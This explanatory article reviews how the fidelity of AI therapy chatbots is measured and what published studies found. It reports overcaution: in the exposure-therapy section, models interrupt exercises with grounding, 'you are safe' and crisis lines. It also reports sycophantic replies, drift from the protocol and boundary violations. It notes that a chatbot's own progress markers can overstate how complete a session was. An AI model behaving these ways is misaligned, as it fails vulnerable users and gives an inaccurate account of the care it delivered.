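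Pillai and colleagues tested LLM judges on therapy delivered by people, which is longer and messier than a typical chat. They used 318 hour-long sessions of CBT for people with serious mental illness, including psychosis. Supervisors rated 30 of the sessions on a 60-item scale designed for CBT for psychosis. The researchers then varied how many items a judge scored at once, and whether it gave its score first or began by quoting relevant passages from the transcript.

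The researchers' preferred judge, a small model called Qwen3.5-9B, worked best when it scored six items at a time and quoted the evidence first. Its balanced accuracy was then 72%, compared with 61% when it scored all 60 items at once and 50% for guessing. But a larger model, Gemma4-26B, had its highest kappa (0.50) with all 60 items at once and a round of self-criticism. A company therefore has to test such choices on its own judge. The preferred judge's kappa of 0.46 was well below the 0.71 between supervisors, and may be slightly too high because the researchers chose the set-up on the same 30 sessions.

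They also checked whether the judge could tell CBT from supportive conversation, using a separate trial in which one therapist gave some patients the first and others the second. Across 102 sessions, the judge scored CBT clearly higher on four of five skills, including homework and work on key thoughts. The difference on the fifth skill, guided discovery (using questions to help patients examine their own thinking), could have been due to chance. The evidence columns of a thought record depend on this skill, so a company should check its judge's scores on that step with particular care.

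*TherapyGym* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.56 between its LLM judge and experts on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, and compares this with a reliability of 0.59 for human raters in an early study of the scale. The correlation doesn't show whether the judge is too lenient, because adding two points to every score it gave would leave the correlation unchanged.

### Compute coverage, drift rate and position

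Once the judge is good enough, the company can calculate coverage, the drift rate and the position of drift. The drift rate is the share of the AI's turns that depart from the protocol. To find the position of drift, the company divides each session into tenths and calculates the drift rate in each.

The table shows results for 449 ARC sessions. Coverage here means the techniques and assessments from tested approaches, such as making an action plan. The researchers estimated coverage with a statistical model, while the drift figures are simple shares of turns.

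| Session | Coverage | Turns marked as drift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory and thinking check-in | 92% | 11.5% |
| Mental health check-in | 91% | 7.9% |
| Exploring Your Past | 86% | 2.0% |
| Memory and thinking skills | 80% | 11.4% |
| Social wellness | 59% | 5.2% |
| Physical wellness | 54% | 24.4% |

Coverage can be low even when drift is low. In the social wellness sessions, ARC rarely strayed from the protocol but left out about four in ten of the required components. A company that counted only forbidden or off-topic turns would have missed these omissions. The check-ins scored highest, but they were also simpler, because ARC only had to review earlier information and ask structured questions.

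Users didn't seem to mind the omissions. On average, they rated ARC's usefulness between 3.6 and 3.9 out of 5, depending on the day, and felt that it tailored its conversations to them.

Across all sessions, the judge marked 455 of ARC's 4,338 turns as drift, or 10.5%. These turns came from only 160 sessions, so most sessions had none and some had a lot. The average drift rate describes neither group well, so a company should also report the share of sessions with any drift.

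In five of the six session types, drift was less frequent early on and peaked later. In the physical wellness sessions, it rose from 3% of turns in the first tenth of the session to 38% between 60% and 70% of the way through. Viranda and colleagues didn't formally test this pattern or establish its cause. Models may follow their instructions less closely as a conversation gets longer, or the later steps may be harder. A reviewer who reads only the openings would miss most of the drift, and in a thought record would also miss the evidence and the balanced thought, which come in the second half.

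### Correct for the judge's mistakes

The figure of 10.5% is only as good as the judge. In the 12-session audit, the human coders marked 30 turns as drift. The judge marked 15 of those turns and no others. If it also found half of the drift in the other sessions, and raised no false alarms there, then

true drift rate = marked rate / share of drift found = 10.5% / 0.5 = 21%

So the AI might have drifted in one turn in five instead of one in ten. But 15 out of 30 is only a rough estimate of the share of drifting turns found. Even if the turns were independent, that share could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 67%, which puts the true drift rate between 16% and 32%. Drifting turns also tend to come in runs, averaging about two turns in ARC. If each run counts as one observation, the 30 turns amount to only about 15 observations, and the range for the drift rate widens to roughly 14%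 to 38%.

The lack of false alarms is uncertain too. Twelve sessions of average length contain about 116 of ARC's turns, so the judge had fewer than 90 chances to raise one. A false-alarm rate of 3% could easily produce none. The corrected estimate would then be lower:

(10.5% − 3%) / (50% − 3%) ≈ 16%

The 36 held-out sessions cast more doubt on the 21%. In those sessions, the judge's average drift rate was two percentage points higher than the human coders'. The judge must have raised some false alarms, because otherwise it couldn't have marked more drift than the coders did.

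Pillai and colleagues used a more general correction, called prediction-powered inference. It adjusts the judge's average over all sessions by the gap between people and the judge in the sessions that both have scored:

corrected average = judge's average + (human average − judge's average in the shared sessions)

The correction can be large. When Gemma4-26B gave its scores before its reasons, its estimate of the share of items therapists met was about 24 to 28 percentage points too high. The preferred Qwen judge's estimate was off by about one point.

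With a rough version of that correction, ARC's drift rate is about 19.5% based on the audit, where the judge's drift rates averaged nine points below the human ones. It is about 8.5% based on the 36 sessions, where the judge's rates averaged two points above. Given the uncertainty in the audit's gap alone, the rate could be anywhere from 6.5% to 32.5%. The audit has the advantage of fresh sessions, but the other set is three times as large, so neither clearly settles the question. The 21% suggests that the judge may have missed half of the drift, but a company shouldn't quote it as ARC's drift rate. Viranda and colleagues rightly treat all their drift results as exploratory.

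The coverage results are more reliable. In both sets of sessions, the judge's coverage scores were on average within six points of the human scores. ARC's main problem, leaving out required components, is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the judge's scoring.

A larger audit would narrow the range. A company needs about 100 independent examples of drift to estimate, within ten percentage points, the share of drift that a judge finds. With ten AI turns per session and a drift rate of 20%, that means about 50 sessions, or closer to 100 if drifting turns come two in a row. Two people could code that many ten-minute exercises in a few weeks.

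### Count the sessions with every step

An average coverage of 90% can mean that fewer than half of users get the whole exercise. Suppose the AI delivers each of the seven steps in 90% of sessions, and missing one step doesn't change its chance of missing another. Then 48% of sessions include all seven steps, by the same calculation as for the seven premises. For 90% of sessions to be complete, the AI would have to deliver each step about 98.5% of the time.

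In practice, omissions probably cluster in particular sessions. If the AI skips every step in one session in ten and none in the others, 90% of sessions are complete. If it skips the same number of steps overall but never more than one per session, only 30% of sessions are complete. The company has to count complete sessions because it can't work out their number from average coverage.

It should also report each step separately. If the AI delivers six of the steps in about 98% of sessions but asks for evidence against the thought in only 40%, average coverage is still 90%. Most users would then get a thought record without its central step.

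### Set thresholds before looking at the results

The usual pass marks for human therapists don't help much in deciding how much coverage is enough. *Therapist competence, therapy quality, and therapist training* argues that raters agree too little on the scales used to rate therapists, and that nobody has shown the scales to be valid. Moyers and colleagues say that the MITI's thresholds come from expert opinion, and they set no limit for persuading and confronting because they lack data. *From Persuasion to Partnership*, an article on vets' use of motivational interviewing, also says that the thresholds come from expert opinion.

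A pass mark based on a total score also lets strengths make up for a serious gap. On the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, a therapist who scores 4 on ten items and 0 on guided discovery has 40 points and passes. She would also pass in *An evaluation of the effect of an educational intervention*, a trial that set the mark at 39. The epilepsy trial avoided this problem by requiring at least 2 on every item of the revised scale, as well as half of the total marks.

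A company could likewise set a threshold for each core step and a much stricter one for each dangerous act. It should choose them before seeing any results, or it may be tempted to pick ones its product already meets. The thresholds will still be judgements about acceptable delivery, since no study has shown how much coverage a thought record needs before it helps.

The sample has to be large enough to show whether the AI meets the threshold. Suppose the company wants the AI to ask for evidence against the thought in at least 90% of sessions. If coders find this step in 95 of 100 sessions, the true rate could still be as low as 89%. Finding it in 190 of 200 would be enough, because the true rate would then likely be at least about 91%. Checking for dangerous acts takes far more sessions. If coders find none in 300 sessions, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 1,000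 sessions a month in an app that delivers 100,000 a month.

### Separate helpful departures from harmful ones

Some departures are good for the user, such as putting the thought record aside after a bereavement. The scale that Pillai and colleagues used lets raters mark an act as "appropriately omitted", which counts the same as doing it well.

ARC's results show why the type of drift matters. The check-ins were for assessment only, so any advice counted as drift. In the memory check-in, 34 of the 38 runs of drift included an action that the session didn't allow. Some participants may have welcomed a memory tip, though the study can't show whether it helped them. Boundary violations are harder to excuse, and 49 of the 65 runs in the physical wellness sessions included one.

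Coders should therefore mark first whether the AI departed from the protocol, then whether something the user had already said justified the departure. They shouldn't base the second decision on the user's later reaction, because people often like being reassured. The company can then report total drift and justified drift side by side. People outside the company should make the second decision, or at least check it, because the company has an incentive to call its AI's departures justified.

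If the same justified departure keeps occurring, it should be added to the protocol. For example, the protocol should require the AI to stop the exercise when a user mentions suicide. Only a randomised comparison can show whether a departure helped, regardless of how the coders judged it.

### Measure again after every change

These figures apply to one model with one set of instructions. If the company changes either, it should run the same simulated users again and draw a new sample of real sessions. Each simulated conversation needs several runs, because the model words its replies differently each time. The company needs about 140 sessions from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 95% to 85% in the share of sessions where the AI asks for evidence against the thought.

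If the company replaces the model behind the judge, drift may appear to fall just because the new judge is more lenient. To rule this out, the company can keep a fixed set of human-coded transcripts and have each new judge score them before it scores anything else. People also need to code some sessions from each new version of the AI, since it may drift in ways that none of the judge's examples cover.

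## How AI systems have scored on therapy fidelity

Published fidelity scores for AI therapy systems range from zero to higher than those of licensed therapists. Much of the difference comes from how researchers tested the systems. Some scored whole sessions and others scored single replies. The patients were real or simulated, and the raters were clinicians or LLM judges. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, a systematic review, found only ten studies of models used to support treatment, and half of those used written case descriptions.

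OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since these studies. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from September, already covers Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. But it scores how models handle high-risk mental health conversations, so a good result doesn't show that a model can deliver a treatment the way it was tested.

### Every phase completed, with little judgement

The most detailed scores come from *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* (Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues, 2026), in which ten clinicians rated 48 complete sessions with the chatbot on the 14 items of the Quality of Behavioral Activation Scale. The paper appeared in September 2026, but the chatbot ran on a version of GPT-4o from August 2024.

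The chatbot's instructions divide one session into seven phases: an introduction, an explanation of the treatment, finding activities, planning them, solving problems, rewards and a closing. In early tests, the chatbot followed the protocol less closely when the conversation was freer, so the team had it go through the phases in a fixed order. GPT-4o also played the users, based on four case descriptions of depressed young people that the team varied by severity, openness and other characteristics.

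The average score was 4.03 out of 6, where 3 counts as satisfactory for a human therapist. The chatbot did best at assessing mood (5.42) and planning activities (4.98). It did worst at explaining positive reinforcement, the idea that people repeat what rewards them (2.92), and at encouraging users to watch how their activities affect their mood (3.02). That second weakness matters because the woman with low mood learned from her mood diary that phoning her sister helped and afternoons in bed didn't. Scores also varied a lot between sessions. The explanation of reinforcement was satisfactory in 27 sessions and fell short in the other 21.

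Kuhlmeier and colleagues report that the chatbot completed all seven phases in every session. They checked this by searching the transcripts for signs such as the markers the chatbot produced as it went through them. But two sessions scored low on nearly every item. In one, the user asked general questions about motivation and stress. In the other, the user kept asking, "What if that doesn't help?" The chatbot answered each question and never returned to the plan. A company that relies on its AI's own progress markers could count sessions like these as complete.

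The clinicians mainly criticised the chatbot's weak clinical reasoning. For example, it accepted an evening nap as an activity without checking whether it was suitable. For someone who already spends her afternoons in bed, napping may be a habit that behavioural activation should change.

Real users would probably be harder to help. The clinicians rated the simulated users 1.23 out of 6 for difficulty and 2.75 for authenticity, and criticised how readily they went along with suggestions. One clinician said real patients usually start with "I don't know any activities." The chatbot's safety rating of 5.90 is also weak evidence, because the sessions never tested its crisis instructions. The team had given the severely depressed simulated users suicidal thoughts, but none disclosed them.

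The figure of 4.03 is approximate too. When another therapist rated 18 of the sessions, the two scores for each session differed by 0.68 points on average (ICC 0.55). The study also didn't have human therapists deliver the same session, so it can't show whether a person would have done better.

### Scores above those of licensed therapists

Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human therapists in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, published in *Nature Medicine*. The study comes from Limbic, which makes the Limbic Care app. In the study, 227 participants had a live session with a plain model (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), the same model plus Limbic's "cognitive layer", or a licensed CBT therapist. Then 22 clinicians scored anonymised transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale.

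Emora Health, a care provider, says in its blog post *AI outperformed therapists* that the layer analyses each message for emotions and safety concerns, revises the model's draft reply, and leads the session through the stages of CBT, from setting an agenda to closing.

Models with the layer scored 43% higher on average than plain models, and they also outscored the therapists. But a percentage increase doesn't show whether a session was good enough. If the plain models averaged 35 points out of 66, a 43% increase would take them to 50, well above the usual pass mark of 40, but from an average of 25 they would reach only 36.

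The comparison with therapists applies to a narrow situation. All the sessions were by text, so the therapists had to type and couldn't hear or see the participants. Each participant had only one session, which leaves out much of what therapists do, such as learning the next week that the homework went wrong and changing the plan.

The scale may also favour the software layer, because it gives points for setting an agenda and assigning homework. *TherapyGym* tested eight models, including GPT-5, in conversations of five exchanges with a simulated patient. Gemini scored 0.95 out of 1 for understanding, but every model did poorly on agenda and homework. Software that makes a model set an agenda will therefore raise the model's score, whether or not a short exercise needs an agenda.

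Limbic also has a commercial interest in the result. Clinicians scored anonymised transcripts, which protects against biased scoring, but the company still chose the therapists, the plain models' instructions and the format. An independent team should repeat the comparison, preferably with newer models, which may need the layer less.

The study's evidence linking the layer to recovery is weaker. Rollwage and colleagues analysed 19,674 conversations from 8,920 people who used the company's app in ordinary life. Of the users with the most exposure to the layer, 52% recovered, against 33% of those with less. But the layer is most active during structured sessions, so exposure depends partly on what users choose to do, and keener users may have recovered more often anyway. Some users were also NHS patients seeing a human therapist at the time. In the company's randomised trial of Limbic Care,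 symptoms fell no faster with the app than with a digital workbook.

GPT-5.2, a newer model, also scored higher than human therapists in *Mind Companion* (2026), a study of acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), which teaches people to accept difficult thoughts and act on their values. Eleven raters, nearly all of them therapists or psychiatrists, compared single replies by the model with what the human therapist had originally said. They judged 90% of the model's replies to be in line with ACT, but only 38% of the therapists'. Only four of the raters had good knowledge of ACT. Single replies are also a poor sample of a therapist's work, because a question like "And what happened then?" can be the right one in the middle of a session but doesn't look like any particular therapy on its own.

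### Easy agreement and constant questions

Smaller models have done worse than therapists. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of LLMs in Delivering Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, Bedi, Bucur and colleagues (2026) used 17 role-played CBT sessions from YouTube, in which licensed professionals played the therapists and actors played the clients. They had five models write the therapist's next reply at each point in the sessions. GPT-4o then scored the replies on six items from the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale. The table shows results for the therapists and two of the models.

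| Skill, scored 0 to 6 | Therapists | GPT-4o-mini | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding | 3.88 | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 4.35 | 3.76 | 3.65 |
| Collaboration | 3.18 | 2.24 | 2.82 |
| Guided discovery | 3.41 | 3.06 | 3.88 |
| Focus on key thoughts and behaviour | 3.53 | 2.47 | 3.06 |
| Strategy for change | 3.29 | 2.12 | 2.71 |

GPT-4o-mini was furthest behind on strategy and focus, which depend on knowing where the session should go. All five models were small even for March 2026, when the paper appeared, so the gap may be narrower with current models. The judge's scores also call for caution, because the therapists averaged 3.6 points per item, about the usual pass mark, even though these were demonstrations by professionals.

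Bedi and colleagues also found that several models' replies were too agreeable. For example, GPT-4o-mini generated this reply to a client: "Absolutely, your feelings and decisions should be what matter most." A reply like this is friendly, but it gives the client no reason to examine the thought.

Some models asked questions almost all the time. On a scale from 0 to 2 for exploring the client's feelings, the therapists scored 0.91 and GPT-4o-mini 1.94. But asking more questions didn't mean a higher score for guided discovery. Two small models, Mistral (0.78) and Qwen 7B (0.41), explored feelings less than the therapists did but scored higher on guided discovery. *Move by Move* (2026), which sorts each turn into a type of therapeutic move, also found that models keep probing much more than clinicians do. In a thought record, another question about the sadness delays the evidence columns, though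 it may feel attentive.

Bedi and colleagues then gave the models relevant passages from CBT tutorials, and most of the skill scores fell. The models given these passages saw only the last three turns of the conversation, while the others saw its history, so the missing context, rather than the passages, may have lowered the scores.

Teferra, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing*, used a similar method to test a July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini on 154 sessions with 3,706 therapist turns. On average, its replies scored only 0.29 for similarity in meaning to the therapists' replies, where 1 would mean identical. An automated judge still gave its replies 0.72 out of 1 for fitting the conversation, and the two measures were unrelated.

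Neither figure is a fidelity score. Two good therapists would also word their replies differently, and the researchers didn't measure by how much. A more useful finding is that the therapists more often clarified something or ended the session, while the model kept the conversation going with empathy and reflection. The model's replies were also much longer, a pattern Bedi and colleagues noticed too, so raters who don't know which transcripts come from an AI may often be able to guess.

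The similarity scores fell slightly as sessions went on. If the reported slope of −0.0005 is per therapist turn, the drop over an average session of 24 turns is about 0.01, which is negligible. This doesn't contradict the later drift in the ARC study, because Teferra and colleagues put the human therapist's words back into the conversation after every turn. If the model skipped a step, the omission didn't carry over into later turns. *Move by Move* found that models made a markedly different mix of moves when they led the session from the start than when they continued a human's session. A company should therefore test its AI in conversations that the AI has led.

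### How reassurance can defeat an exposure exercise

In exposure therapy, people face what they fear, so an AI model that comforts them at the wrong moment can undo the exercise. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, patients retell a traumatic memory in detail. The therapist says little, keeps them focused on the memory and regularly asks how distressed they are. By staying with the memory, patients learn that remembering isn't dangerous and that they can bear the distress without anyone soothing them.

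Grounding means directing someone's attention to the present, for example to their breathing or the floor under their feet. It can help a person who has a flashback on a bus. During exposure, however, it takes the patient's attention off the memory, as avoidance does. A patient who is told they are safe may also conclude that they coped only because of the reassurance.

Suhas and colleagues tested how models respond at such moments, using 250 turns from synthetic therapy conversations. In one, a patient relives a car crash and is highly distressed. A reply that follows the protocol only asks for his distress rating. Qwen 3.5 instead told him that he was safe in the room and asked him to take a slow breath. Three LLM judges scored replies from four models. The table shows average protocol fidelity, from 0 to 1, by how serious the situation appeared.

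| Model | Routine (12 cases) | Distress (57) | Near crisis (175) | Imminent risk (6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

Three of the models acknowledged the patient's distress almost every time, so a test of empathy would have missed the problem. The most common mistake was grounding the patient. Gemini also repeatedly treated memories as present emergencies. For example, it told a patient recalling a hostage situation to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene. The judges flagged 274 cases in which models brought up crisis lines or emergency services during the exercise, only two of them by Sonnet.

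Six cases are too few to establish the "crisis cliff" that Suhas and colleagues describe in the last column. If Qwen's true rate of following the protocol were still 36%, as in the near-crisis cases, it would fail all six about 7% of the time (0.64⁶), so the fall to zero could be due to chance. The paper also gives two figures for how appropriate Sonnet's replies were in these six cases, 0.72 in one table and 0.33 in another. The decline between distress and near crisis is better supported because it is based on 232 cases.

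The last column, imminent risk, may also mix people in danger now with people remembering past danger, who need opposite responses. Another model, GPT-5.4, assigned the severity levels. Imminent risk was supposed to mean acute suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but GPT-5.4 also gave that label to the hostage memory, even though the patient was describing a past event.

The three judges also had poor agreement on therapeutic appropriateness (κ = 0.27). Claude Opus 4.6 gave the replies an average of 0.52, while GPT-5.4 gave them 0.90. Agreement was better for protocol fidelity (κ = 0.61), so the figures in the table are more dependable than those for appropriateness. Suhas and colleagues think Opus rated the replies as exposure therapy, while GPT-5.4 rated them as ordinary support. That is plausible, but no clinician scored any of the replies.

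The paper attributes the mistakes to the models' safety training, which rewards them for calming people and pointing them to help. That explanation fits, but the researchers didn't compare the same model with and without safety training, so the models may instead have failed to recognise the exercise.

### Whether caution is right when no clinician is present

A developer could reply that models should interrupt exposure. A therapist who keeps a patient in a traumatic memory has assessed the patient beforehand, agreed the exercise with them and can see how they are coping. A chatbot in a public app usually has none of these safeguards. Someone could die if the chatbot mistakes an emergency for a memory, which is worse than spoiling an exercise by interrupting it unnecessarily.

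This argument is convincing for prolonged exposure, but it implies that an unsupervised app shouldn't offer the treatment at all. An app that starts an exposure exercise and then interrupts it causes the distress without providing the benefit.

The conflict is sharper for thought challenging, which companies do offer without supervision. Suhas and colleagues gave the same four models 146 cognitive restructuring exercises, each with a situation and an unhelpful thought. All four scored between 0.93 and 0.96 overall. The task was to write both the challenge and the balanced thought for the client, so these scores don't show that the models can lead someone through a thought record.

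The researchers then added statements of distress, such as thoughts of self-harm, to 29 exercises. Sonnet often acknowledged the statement, did the exercise and ended with a question about safety. The judges counted this as interference, and Sonnet's score for avoiding it fell from 0.99 to 0.61. Qwen and Gemini kept nearly perfect scores because they did the exercise without adding safety content. Some of GPT-OSS-20B's replies failed in another way, by stopping mid-sentence or leaving out the balanced thought.

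In an app with no clinician, Sonnet's behaviour is clearly better than Qwen's or Gemini's, though Sonnet should also have stopped the exercise. The researchers had told the models to leave out crisis resources unless the danger was imminent, so Qwen and Gemini were following instructions. A reply can therefore score high on fidelity and still be unsafe in a public app, so a company should decide which standard applies before it scores any replies.

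Caution can also do harm outside a clinic. People with obsessive–compulsive disorder often seek reassurance compulsively, and receiving it typically makes the disorder worse. *Reassurance Robots* (2026) examined online posts about seeking reassurance from chatbots. One person reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering requests for reassurance, while another said that AI had encouraged compulsions.

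When nobody else is watching, it makes sense for a model to ask whether the user is in danger and to give a helpline number if he may be. But it can't verify that he is safe, so it makes no sense to tell him so. In the exposure test, between 34% and 42% of the replies from Sonnet, Qwen and Gemini contained the phrase "you are safe".

Software designed for exposure may still be able to deliver some of it. *Explore LLM-enabled Tools to Facilitate Imaginal Exposure Exercises for Social Anxiety* (2026) presents a chatbot, developed with mental health professionals, that writes vivid scenes of parties or job interviews for people to imagine. Participants found it helpful for preparing for the real situations. The risks are lower than with traumatic memories, and the chatbot is meant to support homework from therapy. But the participants' impressions don't show how well the exercise followed the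 protocol.

### What more structure can fix

Developers can build the protocol into the software instead of relying on written instructions alone. Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Structure Matters* with the Self-Attachment Technique, a self-help therapy in which people imagine caring for themselves as a child. They randomly assigned 66 Farsi speakers to use one of three GPT-4o chatbots for eight days. The first used several agents and moved through 12 programmed stages. The second had the same therapy content in one long set of instructions, and the third was a plain model with no therapy content.

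Users rated the staged version 3.96 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.04 for the single set of instructions and 3.21 for the plain model. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the researchers compared seven ratings. It may come from the staged version's shorter messages, which averaged 230 characters, compared with 635 for the plain model. None of the other differences was statistically significant, and the plain model had the highest average for empathy. The staged version also had a long-term memory and chose exercises to suit each user, so the study can't isolate the effect of the stages. No one rated whether the chatbots delivered the therapy correctly.

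*Move by Move* provides more direct evidence. When the researchers gave models a list of therapeutic moves as tools they could call, the models' mix of moves came about twice as close to that of human clinicians. Putting the same list in the written instructions had little effect. These results don't show that patients benefit, but they suggest that how developers build in a protocol matters as much as whether the model has it.

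Structure is best at preventing omissions. In a thought record, the software can require an entry under "evidence against" before the user moves on to the balanced thought. It can't check whether the entry is a fact or only an impression, so the model still has to judge that. A model that agrees too easily will praise a poor entry, and one with weak clinical reasoning will accept it.

Kuhlmeier and colleagues suggest writing some of this judgement into the chatbot's instructions, with rules for checking unsuitable answers and returning to the exercise after a digression. They present these rules as ideas to test. A company could try them on simulated users who give vague evidence, reject every suggestion or keep asking for reassurance, because the cooperative users in the 48 sessions rarely tested the chatbot's judgement.

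## Trials of AI therapy systems themselves

A fidelity score measures how fully an AI delivers the steps of a thought record, but an AI can deliver every step without helping its users. To measure the benefit, researchers have to randomly assign people to the system or to a comparison condition.

### When borrowed evidence is not enough

Earlier research may be enough if a company offers a low-risk exercise to people with everyday worries and says only where the exercise comes from. If the company claims that its system relieves depression or anxiety, it needs a trial of that system, because researchers can't estimate the system's effect from trials of other treatments. It also needs a trial if it offers the system as treatment to people with a diagnosis, or in place of a therapist. Those people are at greater risk if the system doesn't work, because they may put off getting better care.

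For some systems, little existing evidence applies. A company whose model designs a new exercise for each user can't rely on trials of an existing one. If an audit shows that the AI often leaves out a core step, the company should fix that before it pays for a trial. Otherwise the trial will test an exercise that the company never meant to offer.

### Therabot and the staff behind it

In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College. Suhas and colleagues call this the most rigorous trial to date. It included 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder; 106 got Therabot and 104 went on a waiting list. The researchers prompted users daily for four weeks, then let them use the app unprompted for another four. At four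 and eight weeks, symptoms in all three diagnostic groups had improved significantly more with Therabot than on the waiting list.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports average improvements of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns about weight and body image. These figures measure change from users' own symptoms before the trial. In the 2021 analysis of digital CBT, depression scores also fell by more than a third in people who received only usual care, so the whole 51% can't be attributed to Therabot. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, called the results comparable to "gold-standard cognitive therapy", but the trial didn't assign anyone to a therapist. Heinz and colleagues call for trials against an active control and against in-person therapy of similar length.

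People used Therabot for about six hours on average in the first four weeks. It held open-ended conversations based on CBT and other therapies, so the trial can't show whether any single exercise worked.

The treatment in the trial also included staff supervision, so a company that offered the same chatbot without it would be offering a different treatment. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate replies, such as medical advice, 13 times. Bad replies were rare, given that participants sent roughly 27,000 messages, but there was still one correction for every eight users and one safety intervention for every seven. At that rate, an app with 100,000 similar users would need about 14,000 safety interventions.

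When the results came out, Michael Heinz, the first author, said that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), Therabot was still in beta testing in July 2026, with several trials finishing or about to start. Heinz and Jacobson have founded a company to bring it into use.

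### A therapy chatbot against ChatGPT

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) compared a purpose-built chatbot with a general assistant in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. A trial with a waiting-list control can't show whether a purpose-built chatbot helps more than the general assistants most people already use. The purpose-built chatbot, ChatMind, delivered solution-focused therapy instead of CBT. It asked users about their problem and what they expected, then helped them find a solution or a small step towards one.

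The analysis included 147 of the 185 adults who enrolled: 44 who used ChatMind, 60 who used ChatGPT and 43 who only filled in questionnaires. The researchers asked both chatbot groups to hold nine sessions over three weeks, and told the ChatGPT group to talk to ChatGPT as if it were an AI therapist. In the ChatMind group, 39% completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% in the ChatGPT group.

PHQ-9 scores improved by 2.7 points more with ChatMind, and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT, than with no chatbot. ChatMind's advantage over ChatGPT was 0.2 points, but the interval ran from 2.6 points in its favour to 2.2 points against it, so the two may be equally good or one may be clearly better. Neither chatbot had a statistically significant effect on anxiety, well-being or scores on a second depression questionnaire.

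Even the benefit over no chatbot is uncertain. ChatMind's result had a p-value of 0.046 after correction for the number of tests, just under the usual limit of 0.05. But Kuta and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement, and a two-sided test would have given about 0.09. Between 35% and 40% of each group didn't return the final questionnaire. Participants also knew which group they were in, and most liked the idea of AI therapy from the start, so those who got no chatbot may have been disappointed.

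### Students with an AI, group therapy or neither

In the largest of these trials, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues assigned 995 Israeli university students with psychological distress to 12 weeks with an AI called Kai, 12 weeks of face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list (*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, 2026). Kai mixes CBT with several other approaches, including acceptance and commitment therapy and mindfulness, and also offers free conversation. Its software flags signs of acute distress, and licensed clinicians review the flags.

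Anxiety scores on the GAD-7 ended about 2.2 points lower with Kai than with either group therapy or the waiting list. Depression improved by 2.0 points more on the PHQ-9 with Kai than on the waiting list, and well-being improved more than in both other groups. Post-traumatic stress symptoms didn't differ between the groups. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reported that students "responded better" to the AI than to in-person group therapy.

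A second paper, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), analyses 977 students, apparently from the same trial. The average scores it reports make the anxiety result look rather different.

| Average GAD-7 score | Before | After 12 weeks | Three months later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kai | 7.2 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
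| Group therapy | 7.5 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Waiting list | 7.5 | 8.7 | 8.8 |

Anxiety fell by less than a point with Kai and rose by more than a point in the other two groups. This doesn't invalidate the comparison, because participants were randomly assigned and all three groups experienced the same events. Preventing a rise in anxiety would be a real benefit, but a company couldn't tell users to expect a two-point drop.

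Group therapy did no better than the waiting list on anxiety, although students attended ten of the 12 sessions on average, so beating it on anxiety was no harder than beating the waiting list. Group size may be one reason. The trial registration, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), lists a planned 20 members per group, which leaves little time for each student. Group therapy did beat the waiting list on depression, but Kai's advantage over group therapy on that measure was only 0.65 points and didn't meet the researchers' own threshold for significance.

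The registration is dated 12 May 2025, but the trial began on 1 April, according to the published paper. The registration also lists substance use as a primary outcome, but the paper does not. Only 64% of students responded at the three-month follow-up. Kai's advantage in anxiety persisted among them, and the trial was large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. There is therefore fairly good evidence that Kai helps distressed students, but only weak evidence that it can replace a competent therapist.

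### The same lessons with and without AI

None of these trials isolates what the AI adds, because the comparison groups didn't get the same therapy content in another form. *GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that does isolate this, in dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), which teaches skills for handling strong emotions. All 45 students received the same mindfulness lessons for 30 days. One group had only web pages and videos, another also had a general chatbot, and a third had a chatbot that was given instructions and reference material for DBT, led students through practice situations and gave them feedback.

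The DBT chatbot got people to practise more. Its users met the target of four sessions a week in 71% of weeks, compared with 53% for the web pages and 42% for the general chatbot. The groups didn't differ on mindfulness, difficulty with emotions or change in mood during a session, but with 42 people finishing, the study could have missed any effect that wasn't very large.

One result did favour the DBT chatbot. The wording of users' messages became more positive over a session than with the general chatbot (d = 0.99). Human raters largely agreed with the software's scores, so the software probably measured the wording well. But someone who describes a quarrel and then completes an exercise will write more cheerful sentences at the end, whether or not they feel better. Ye and colleagues rightly say that the measure doesn't capture users' emotions.

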